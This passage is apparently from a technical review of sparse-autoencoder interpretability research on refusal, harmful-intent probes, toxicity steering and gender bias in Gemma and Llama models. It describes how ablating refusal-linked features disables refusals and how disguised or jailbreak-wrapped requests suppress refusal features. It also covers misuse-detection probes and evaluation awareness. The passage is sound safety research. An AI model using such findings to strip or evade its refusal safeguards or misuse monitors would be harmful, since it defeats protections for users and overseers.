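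Galichin and colleagues used refusal as their main example of drift. They ran a base dictionary for layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B on both the base and chat versions of the model. In each, they picked the 64 features whose strength rose most from harmless to harmful instructions, then combined those features' decoder directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The features picked in the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, and those picked in the base model reached 0.34. Only five features were in both groups.

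The difference between chat-selected and base-selected features was larger when Galichin and colleagues steered the chat model. Removing the combination of chat-selected features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from about 100% to 10%. This was as effective as removing the refusal direction. Removing the base-selected combination reduced the share only to about 70%. Adding the chat-selected combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts, compared with under 5% for the base-selected one. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training put existing features to a new use.

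The steering results are good evidence that a dictionary trained only on a base model and web text can contain directions that control a chat model's refusals. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about 26% of the squared length of the refusal direction, whereas 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for less than 3%. The rest might be spread over many other features or missing from the dictionary.

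The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret because the prompts differed. The chat model received each instruction in its usual conversation format, while the base model received only the instruction and a line break. Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent in base models, but *Base LLMs refuse too* reports many refusals from the base version of Gemma 2 9B when its prompt marked one speaker as an assistant. A refusal is not an especially likely continuation of a bare instruction, so some of the difference between the two groups of features may come from the prompts rather than from chat training. Giving both models the same assistant-style prompt would show whether it does.

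In either case, the labels on these features would mislead someone studying the chat model. A labelling model given only the base model's web passages could not have produced labels that reflect a feature's later role in refusals.

### Joint dictionaries for base and chat models

Another way to find what chat training adds is to train one dictionary on both models at once. Jack Lindsey and others introduced this method, called a crosscoder, in 2024. Each feature has a single strength fᵢ on each token, computed from both models' activations, but two decoder directions:

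h(base) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(base) + b(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(chat) + b(chat)

The directions here can have lengths other than 1. If a feature is equally useful for both models, its base and chat directions should have similar lengths. If only the chat model uses the feature, its base direction should shrink to zero, and the feature counts as chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most chat-only features in the original kind of crosscoder are artefacts of its training. That training uses an L1 penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. The paper identifies two ways this penalty can make a concept shared by both models look chat-only.

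A feature can look chat-only when the base model also has the concept, but more weakly. Suppose the concept adds 2.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit added. Representing the base model's 0.3 would add 0.24 to the loss, while ignoring it adds only the squared error, 0.3² = 0.09. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero.

The second can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept adds 1.0 to each. One shared feature has a penalty of 0.8 × (1.0 + 1.0) = 1.6. A chat-only feature and a separate base-only feature have a penalty of 0.8 each, for the same total. Since training does not favor the shared version, it sometimes produces two features for one concept. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

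A crosscoder feature can appear to exist only in the chat model when it is also present in the base model. The crosscoder may omit the feature's contribution from its reconstruction of the base model's activations, which leaves it in the reconstruction error, or a different feature may represent the same concept in that reconstruction. Researchers checked for both problems in a crosscoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of its 3,176 supposedly chat-only features were at least partly present in the base model. They saw similar problems in Llama 3 models.

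BatchTopK, which Arditi also used for his Llama dictionaries, largely avoids both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of the directions, so a weak base direction can remain. It also allows only a fixed number of active features, which discourages using two for one concept. With BatchTopK, the crosscoder had far fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the check.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. At the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by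 the lengths of their directions gave no such separation.

Some of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder concern harm. Feature 70,149 is active on requests for harmful instructions, and feature 20,384 on unethical content based on stereotypes. In examples from Minder and colleagues, a question about how to build a bomb activates only the first of these features, at 75.8, and a remark about disliking French people activates only the second, at 47.9. Other features respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings, and several relate to refusal. Two example prompts are weak evidence for a feature's exact meaning, but these features at least distinguish different kinds of bad request, which the single refusal direction doesn't.

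Many chat-only features are active on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and 40% of them are active mainly there. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these markers alone brought the output about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did. This agrees with Goodfire's guess about why dictionaries trained on web text work less well for chat, and with the refusal features that Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen.

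One group reports new features and the other reports old ones in new places, but Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't tell these apart. The apparent conflict between these results and feature drift may therefore not be real. Suppose the base model has a direction for crime reporting, and chat training makes the same direction active at the end of harmful requests. On those tokens the direction is active only in the chat model, so a crosscoder could well learn a chat-only feature for harmful requests, even though the direction already existed in the base model.

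One could compare the chat direction of feature 70,149 with every decoder direction in the Gemma Scope base dictionaries for the same layer. A close match would suggest that the concept had drifted. If there were no match, the concept might be new, or it might be too rare in web text for Gemma Scope to have learned it.

*SAE on activation differences* describes the division into shared and exclusive features as blurry and instead proposes training a dictionary on the difference between the base and chat models' activations. Its preliminary results include features for specific changes in behaviour between the two models.

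### Adapting the Gemma 3 dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues avoided some of these problems by adapting the Gemma 3 base dictionaries to the chat models' own replies. Kissane and colleagues had suggested that a model's own replies might be even better training text than LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose replies come from many models. According to McDougall and colleagues, starting from the base dictionary makes training faster and more stable. It also lets researchers compare the two versions feature by feature, because each feature keeps its number.

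McDougall and colleagues cite the July 2024 tests to support this approach, saying that few features need replacing and that features stay interpretable. The tests do show that a short period of further training can repair a dictionary's reconstruction, but the researchers who ran them said they had not checked whether the adapted features were as interpretable as those of a dictionary trained from scratch.

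The evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 by McDougall and colleagues does not compare a base dictionary with its adapted version on the same chat model, or report how far the features moved during adaptation. Most of its measurements use pretraining text, and its interpretability scores by layer are for the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

Anyone who downloads both versions of the autoencoder can measure how far a feature has moved by computing the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions. A low similarity would suggest that the base label no longer fits. A high similarity would be only partial evidence that it still does, because the further training also changes the encoder, which determines when a feature is active. For example, a base feature for violence could keep its direction but become active mainly on violent requests.

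### A direct test for moral features

These experiments test reconstruction, random samples of features, biology and refusals. None tests whether a feature for cruelty, fairness or wrongdoing in a base model persists in its chat version. The closest result is the chat-only feature for stereotypes in Gemma 2 2B.

The fairness feature at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, number 27,967, would be a good candidate for such a test, because its promoted tokens agree with its label. One would run the base dictionary on both versions of the model, with identical text and formatting, on at least three kinds of material:

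- web pages that discuss fair and unfair treatment
- conversations in which a user asks for advice about being treated unfairly
- requests for help with treating someone else unfairly, such as rigging a competition

To test whether a fairness feature persists, researchers would correlate its strength in the base and chat models token by token, and do the same for non-moral features with a similar activation density. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.8 could mean that only the fairness feature had changed or that every feature in the layer had. Readers who don't know which model each passage came from would then judge whether the passages that activate the feature most strongly are about fairness. Finally, researchers would steer both models with the feature, and with random features at the same strength, to see whether the fairness feature has the same effect in both.

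The requests are the most informative part of the test. If the feature behaves the same way in both models on web pages but not on requests, its label is reliable for studying how the chat model processes text about unfairness, but not for studying what determines whether it helps. For Gemma 3, researchers could run the same test on the base and adapted versions of a feature, which would also show whether the further training had changed the feature's meaning.

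## Harmful-request and refusal features in Gemma and Llama chat models

A feature that is active on descriptions of harm may be of little use for detecting harmful requests. "The vet treated a poisoned dog" describes harm but asks for nothing, while "Which houseplants would make a dog ill?" could come from a careful owner or a poisoner. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well the team's own sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests. The post also announced that the team would do less research on sparse autoencoders because of this result and similar ones from other groups.

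### DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment

The usual tool for this task is a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives a prompt the score

s(h) = w · h + c

where h is the residual stream vector, and training on labelled examples sets w and c. Because w has thousands of entries, it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which may not hold for new prompts. A probe that sees only a few features has less room to do this. Smith and colleagues therefore expected feature probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, though not on familiar ones.

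A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The prompts included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, as well as harmless tasks, such as counting words, that contained harmful text. These cases were meant to make the task harder.

| | Training and validation | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
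| Harmless requests | Alpaca | Prompts that only seem toxic; internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-plays and a computer-generated suffix | Two others |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

HarmBench and AdvBench are public collections of harmful requests, and Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes used features from layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, in most cases taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. They were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

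The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, and probes with about 20 fit the training prompts. But they still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to do best.

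Smith and colleagues suspected that the training text was part of the problem, since the original chat dictionaries had been trained on web documents formatted as conversations. They tried fine-tuning these dictionaries on conversations with replies from Gemma, and training new ones from scratch on chat data. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the feature probes and the linear probe. Resetting some features to make room for new ones made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning text. The second result is surprising if the only problem was that the dictionary had seen too few harmful requests. However, they warn that their setup may be too noisy to show small improvements.

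### Why the features did worse

One possibility is that harmful intent is spread over many features. If we replace h with the dictionary's reconstruction, the linear probe's score becomes

s ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant

so each active feature contributes its strength multiplied by w · dᵢ, which measures how closely its decoder direction agrees with the probe's. Suppose that 30 features, for weapons, fraud, stalking and so on, each have a w · dᵢ of 0.2, and that a harmful request activates five of them at a strength of 2.0. Together they add 2.0 to the linear probe's score. But if requests activate the features equally often, a probe that uses just one of them misses five requests out of six. A probe with 20 features does better, but a new jailbreak may activate mostly the other ten.

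Smith and colleagues also consider that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent. People may have defined the category by their own values, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. But they note that this would make the linear probe's success on unfamiliar prompts surprising.

Evaluation awareness is spread across many features in the Gemma 3 1B chat model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for features that distinguish test prompts from real use. A linear probe's direction was predictive, but no feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it, so the closest one accounted for only about 4% of its squared length. Of the features whose strength differed most between the two kinds of prompt, most responded to formatting. The same comparison would show whether the harmful-intent probe's direction is as spread out.

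The dictionary may also lack a feature that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and their dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but a missing feature for harmful intent would not be unusual. A related flaw is feature absorption, in which a broad feature stays inactive on some inputs because a narrower feature already represents the broad concept there. For example, a feature for harmful requests might not activate on requests about bombs because the dictionary has a separate bomb feature.

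The team measured a third cause, information lost in reconstruction, by training a linear probe on the reconstructed vectors. With the original dictionary, this probe scored 0.0018 below the ordinary one on familiar test prompts and 0.048 below it on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, reconstruction raised the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20 on unfamiliar prompts. With the fine-tuned dictionary, the loss on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039, only about a fifth smaller. The same fine-tuning closed about half of the gap for feature probes, so it may have helped more by gathering the concept into fewer features than by restoring lost information.

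The reconstruction may still contain the useful direction despite this result, because the second probe learned its own w and may have learned a worse one. Applying the first probe's w to the reconstructed vectors would help distinguish a missing direction from a poorly learned w.

Finally, a dictionary has features for accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones. In an early version of the experiment, a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe too. They guess that several of these causes contribute.

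### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result beyond harmful intent. It compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Feature probes gave no consistent advantage, even when examples were scarce or mislabeled. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative. This work and the harmful-intent study are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

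Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that the tests use dictionaries for the wrong task. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent already knows the concept and can collect examples of it to train a linear probe. The probe has an advantage because it uses the original activations, which contain more information than a dictionary's imperfect reconstruction. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are more useful when the relevant concept is not known in advance. For instance, researchers have used them to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

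On this view, the question-mark feature was a success for the dictionary, since nobody had thought to look for it. Smith and colleagues agree that dictionaries are useful for exploration, and say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest, could also expose flaws in a dataset. The evidence that dictionaries are poor at detection is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are the best tool for discovery.

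Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He saw more value in cases where people know which concept they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In his example, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Someone who finds the gender features in a dictionary can remove them without needing biographies labelled by gender. Another commenter doubted that this would come up much, because anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting data.

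The Google DeepMind team planned to shift to comparing models, studying models that others had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting reasoning models. It still released new dictionaries that December, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on them is no longer a priority.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the probes Google runs on its Gemini models to detect misuse. They also found that existing kinds of probe struggled with the shift from short inputs to long ones. A score of 0.999 on prompts kept fairly short therefore doesn't mean that detecting harmful requests is solved.

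A commenter also questioned what the experiment measured. The model may have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the benchmarks'. A feature could represent the model's concept exactly and still predict the benchmarks' labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Two months later, another group published a similar test.

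### Separating harm from refusal

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that chat models have separate features for recognising harm and for producing a refusal. The study used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the base-model dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

For each layer, Yeo and colleagues took the ten features closest to the model's refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature affects the probability that the reply starts with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and kept the 20 with the largest effect. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful question, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features appeared in all seven lists for Gemma, and ten for Llama. The researchers call these shared features refusal features and the rest harm features.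 They reason that a refusal is much the same whatever the request, but recognising harm depends on the subject.

The automatic labels only loosely match the division into harm and refusal features. One harm feature, labelled as risky behaviour, is active on the word "overdosing". Some of the example refusal features in Llama have labels about product safety and advertising, and the passages those labels are based on contain warnings to proceed with caution or leave a job to a specialist. The base model presumably learned these features from product warnings, and the chat model may have reused them for refusals. Another example refusal feature has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict, which seems closer to recognising harm.

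That example points to a weakness in the sorting, which depends on how many categories a feature appears in rather than what it does. A general feature for "this request is harmful" would count as a refusal feature because it would appear in all seven lists, while a feature for a particular kind of refusal, such as a legal disclaimer, would count as a harm feature because it would appear in only some.

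A better way to separate harm features from refusal features is to include requests that models decline for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model cannot do, or treated the model as a human being. A feature that is active when a model declines both a request for a bomb recipe and a question with missing information can't simply be detecting harm.

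Joad and colleagues scored each feature by how often it was active on requests the model declined, minus how often it was active on harmless requests the model answered. In the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the highest-scoring features included a small core shared by many of the sets and many others specific to one or a few sets. They report a similar pattern for Llama, but they name Llama 3 8B as the model and Llama 3.1 as the source of the dictionary, so the Llama result is less reliable than the Gemma one.

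The labels of the shared features again don't clearly separate assessing a request as harmful from deciding to refuse it. A language model labelled many of the features as being about harmful requests, prohibited content or disinformation. Several got a harm-related label with examples from one dataset and a label about the model's limitations with examples from another, so the labelling model may simply have described the prompts it was given. Joad and colleagues also looked only at the token just before the reply, by which point the model may have combined its assessment of the request with its decision to refuse.

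### How the two sets are linked

To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues turned down the harm features and measured the refusal features on the markers at the end of the prompt, where the refusal features are most active. Their activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Turning down a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Both Yeo and colleagues and Joad and colleagues found that changing the strength of refusal features also changed how often the models refused.

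Part of the link between the harm features and the refusal features could be geometric overlap. Yeo and colleagues chose both sets because they lie close to the same refusal direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 for the harm features and 0.23 for the refusal features. Turning down the harm features therefore moves the activations away from that direction, which could weaken the refusal features even if the model never passed information from one set to the other. The comparison with random features doesn't rule this out, because those features aren't similarly close to the refusal direction. A cleaner test would change the harm features only on words like "bomb" and then measure the refusal features on the later markers.

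*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* supports the idea that earlier features contribute to refusal. It used three borderline requests that Gemma 2 2B answered, including one about a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium. For that request, it identified an "infectious disease" feature that can trigger a refusal. Because this feature represents a subject rather than a harm, the model may recognize harm partly through features for risky subjects. This would fit the difficulty of finding a single feature for harmful intent.

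Disguised requests give the clearest evidence that the two sets of features differ. Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests that a model had complied with because they were worded to sound harmless, and had GPT-4o reword them to be openly harmful. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the disguised version than on the open one. The last two columns give the same comparison for disguised requests that the model refused anyway.

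| Model | Refusal features, model complied | Harm features, model complied | Refusal features, model refused | Harm features, model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 49% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

When the disguise worked on Llama, activity fell slightly in the harm features and much more in the refusal features. Llama seems to have still represented the request as harmful but not refused it. In Gemma, activity fell considerably in both, so the disguise may also have hidden some of the harm. Yeo and colleagues suggest that this is because features are sensitive to particular words, and the rewording removes many harmful verbs.

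This distinction also explains a result that seems to contradict DeepMind's. Yeo and colleagues trained a linear probe and a probe on the refusal features to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. They then tested both on new openly harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had complied with. The probe on the refusal features was more accurate, averaging 86% against the linear probe's 68% in Gemma, and 75% against 51% in Llama.

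But they wanted to know whether the probe followed the model's refusals, so they counted it as correct when it called a disguised request harmless. The linear probe for Llama got only 3% of these requests right, meaning it called 97% of them harmful. That would have been an excellent result in DeepMind's experiment, where a request counts as harmful even if the jailbreak works. The refusal features got 66% right, so as a harm detector they would have missed about two thirds of the disguised requests.

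The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Llama, a linear probe tracked how harmful the request was, while the refusal features tracked how the model responded. Gemma's probe was less consistent, classifying only 48% of the disguised requests as harmful. The comparison also favours the refusal features, because Yeo and colleagues selected them for their connection with refusals, while the probe's training examples didn't separate refusal from harm. A probe trained on refused and answered requests would make the comparison fairer.

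### Gemma 3 and the newer dictionaries

No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment using Gemma Scope 2 by December 2026. A repeat would be worthwhile because the new suite addresses two of the suspected causes. Its chat dictionaries were trained on the models' own replies, although DeepMind's experiment had already shown that this closes only part of the gap. The larger change is Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the rest. This should reduce absorption, in which a broad feature fails to fire on cases that a narrower feature covers.

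Some of the new features have suitable labels. Neuronpedia has two labels, from different labelling models, for feature 24,919 at layer 31 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model. One is "refusal of explicit or harmful requests", and the other describes phrases that indicate an unsafe or sensitive request. However, the tokens the feature promotes include a closing quotation mark, "termed", and words for "called" or "so-called" in Japanese, Tamil and Chinese. These suggest that it may be active where a writer introduces a term or signals distance from one, as often happens in refusals and warnings. But the feature is halfway through the model, so its direct effect on the output is not decisive evidence of what it represents.

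Feature 417 at layer 13 of the Gemma 3 1B chat model is labeled as declining harmful requests and citing safety policies, and its promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include "uphold", "responsibly" and "refrained". But it is active on 6.6% of tokens in a sample of conversations. Refusals are unlikely to make up that much of the text, so the feature probably responds more broadly to formal or responsible-sounding language.

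*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) is the closest work to a repeat of DeepMind's experiment, and it helps explain why feature probes fail on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained linear safety classifiers on dictionary features, using 1,800 prompts. One classifier used layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, probably with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, and the other used layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then altered the test prompts without changing the request, for example by adding irrelevant sentences or changing the prompt's format.

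Because the classifier is linear, each feature changes its score by exactly the feature's weight times the change in the feature's strength. A feature with a weight of 0.5 whose strength falls by 2.0 lowers the score by 1.0. Features that an alteration repeatedly moved in the same direction contributed, on average, about twice as much to changes in the score as the features with the largest weights. A feature can therefore have little effect on the classifier's score for plain prompts and still cause its mistakes on altered ones.

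Across 27 dictionaries for several models, added context and wrapping moved the features more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. Many jailbreaks also wrap a request in other text, which may partly explain why DeepMind's feature probes did worse on new jailbreaks. For each prompt, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 of the features that moved most consistently. These accounted for 43% of the total contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama, so inspecting only these features would miss around half of what had changed.

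The changes are regular enough to help predict which prompts the classifier will repeatedly get wrong when they are altered. Using only the classifier's margin on the original prompt, Mei and Ma predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the contributions of the selected features, measured on a separate set of alterations, raised these scores to 0.935 and 0.958.

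Gemma Scope 2 features have done better at recognising subjects. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small networks to label every token of a conversation with one of seven business topics, such as healthcare or customer service, using 150 features from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Networks given the raw activations had to be several times larger to do equally well. Dictionaries can therefore have an advantage in detecting known concepts too, at least when the size of the classifier matters. The size advantage would matter little for a single yes-or-no question such as harmful intent, since a linear probe needs only one weight for each dimension of the residual stream.

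## Toxicity and social-bias features

A model can do harm by insulting people or by judging them differently because of their race or gender. Researchers have used Gemma Scope to reduce both problems. The features they worked with mostly respond to swear words, signs of gender or a formal style of writing, and none clearly represents the idea that insults or unequal treatment are wrong.

### Finding toxicity features in Gemma Scope

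Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried to make the Gemma 2 2B base model write less toxic text by steering it away from toxicity features at layers 10 and 20. They ran the same experiments on GPT-2 Small.

To find the features, the researchers wrote a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and ran it through the model and the dictionary. They made one list of the five features with the highest peak activation and another of the ten features active on the most tokens. They then read the labels on Neuronpedia and discarded features that seemed irrelevant, which left between three and eight per list at each layer.

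This search filters features by their labels, so it can discard a toxicity feature whose label is bad. It also used no comparison text, so only the label check would remove a feature for slang or for lists of unconnected words, which would be active on many of the same tokens.

### How far steering lowered toxicity

Goyal and colleagues tried two ways of suppressing a feature. One was ablation, which sets the feature's strength to zero. The other was to subtract its decoder direction d from the residual stream:

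h(new) = h − s × m × d

Here m is the highest strength the feature reached on a large sample of text, and s is a steering strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Suppose m is 40 and the feature has a strength of 6 on the current token. Ablation removes 6 units along d. Steering with s = 2.5 removes 100 units, more than twice the feature's highest observed strength, and the simplest version does so on every token, including the great majority on which the feature is inactive.

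The model then continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 to 1. Ablation lowered the average score by only 0.05 to 0.08. Steering did much more, with one exception:

| How they chose the feature | Layer | Feature | Toxicity at s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on the most tokens | 10 | 14,326 | About 0.11 |
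| Active on the most tokens | 20 | 7,579 | About 0.11 |
| Highest strength | 10 | 11,992 | 0.32 |
| Highest strength | 20 | 13,324 | 0.12 |

Feature 11,992 lowered toxicity somewhat, so the unsteered score must have been above 0.32, and the best features cut it by about two thirds or more. At steering strengths of 1.5 and above, the best features also beat five other methods, including further training on non-toxic text and a prompt telling the model to avoid offensive material.

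Goyal and colleagues also tried steering only when a toxicity feature was active, either across the whole text or just on the tokens that activated it. In Gemma, this worked nearly as well as steering all the time.

A low toxicity score is only meaningful if the model still writes coherent text. GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell almost to zero at high steering strengths, but nearly everything it wrote was incoherent, and a classifier will find few insults in incoherent text. Gemma stayed much more coherent. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations and found about as many fluent ones with steering as without, except in one of the conditional versions at the highest strength. Gemma's general ability also barely changed, with a largest drop of about 2% across seven standard benchmarks.

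The results probably overstate the effect a little, because Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that lowered toxicity most. They also don't report a control with random features, though the two features at layer 10 offer a partial substitute. Both seemed to concern toxicity, yet one brought the score down to 0.11 and the other only to 0.32, so the direction clearly matters. (The comparison is rough, since m differs between features and the pushes were not equally long.)

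Steering with the same base-model dictionaries also reduced toxicity in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Toxicity started at 0.31 and fell by up to 0.13 with steering at layer 10 and by up to 0.19 at layer 20. This is some of the better evidence that a harm-related direction learned from a base model keeps its effect after chat training.

Toxicity after steering also varied with dictionary width, averaging 0.062 higher with 65,000 features than with 16,000. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, since suppressing one narrow toxicity feature does not suppress the others. When they subtracted the sum of all the toxicity features they had found at that layer, the difference shrank to 0.01. Splitting is a plausible explanation, but part of the improvement may come from a steering vector with a larger norm, as with Yu and colleagues' ten features.

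### Swearing and hatred

The steered chat model could still explain why racial slurs are harmful. Its answers resembled the unsteered model's, except that some swear words came out censored or garbled. Goyal and colleagues consider this ideal because they wanted to stop the model from using toxic language without erasing its knowledge of what that language means. The result also suggests that these features are more involved in producing offensive words than in judging them.

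One study defined toxicity as profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks in English, and lists hateful and extremist language among the things it misses. This is a large gap. "Families of that religion should be made to leave the country" contains no rude words, so a feature found with a string of swear words may well be inactive on it. The same feature might activate on "This bloody printer", which insults nobody. A fair test for a hate feature would need both polite hatred and friendly swearing, to see which activates the feature.

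Goodfire's Llama dictionaries help little here because they lack the "toxic" features. Anthropic has reported features for hate and bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers outside Anthropic can't run this test on them.

### Training a toxicity feature with labels

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a dictionary will have a toxicity feature. It may instead produce several narrow features for different kinds of insult.

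SCAR, a method published in November 2024, responds to this criticism. Its developers used labelled examples to train a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model so that one feature, chosen in advance, would track toxicity. Users therefore don't have to search through feature labels or guess which of several partial toxicity features to suppress.

The objection is that such a feature is imposed rather than discovered. It resembles a linear probe built into a dictionary. Given enough labelled examples, the same procedure could produce a feature for almost any property separable in the activations, such as whether a text was written before 1950. So the feature's existence is no evidence that the model groups insults, threats and obscenities as one concept, because that grouping came from the people who labelled the examples.

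Someone who wants a filter for a chatbot can reasonably prefer a feature trained in with labels, because it is sure to exist and can be judged by whether it works. Someone asking which moral concepts a model has learned needs features that nobody specified beforehand. Steering with a trained-in feature could still show that the model's output depends on that direction, but the labels would determine the concept's boundaries.

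### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied Gemma Scope to a classifier that picks up a bias from its training examples. Sam Marks's earlier example of a classifier that guesses professions partly from gender comes from this paper.

Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Gemma 2 2B's activations to distinguish short biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

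The classifier got the profession right only 67.7% of the time. If "professor" is counted as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", it got the gender right 81.9% of the time, so it had mostly learned to predict gender instead of profession. Its accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 18.2%.

To repair the classifier without any balanced examples, they first looked for the features it relied on. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature's strength is set to zero. For example, if the classifier gives the correct profession a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.6 without the feature, the loss rises from −ln 0.9 = 0.11 to −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the feature's effect is 0.40. Computing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients. They kept the 46 features with large enough estimated effects.

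A person then looked up each of these 46 features on Neuronpedia, read the texts that activated it and the output tokens it promoted, and judged that 43 had nothing to do with the profession. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give examples from a much smaller model, Pythia 70M, in an earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Many of its features detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept a feature for words like "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

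Finally, they set the 43 features to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same one-sided examples with those features still at zero.

| Gemma 2 2B classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| 43 random features removed | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| 43 irrelevant features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
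| Trained on balanced examples | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

Removing the features brought the classifier's gender accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had almost stopped relying on gender. Profession accuracy rose only to 76.0% at first, because the classifier had lost most of the features it used and had learned to use few others. After retraining, it performed about as well as a classifier trained on balanced examples.

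The random control makes this result stronger than most in this area, because it shows that the choice of features mattered and that a person reading feature pages could choose them well. Marks and colleagues also removed the 43 features that contributed most to detecting gender, identified using the balanced set. Profession accuracy was then 80.8% before retraining, not much better than the 76.0% with features chosen by human judgement.

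### Whether the task needed a dictionary

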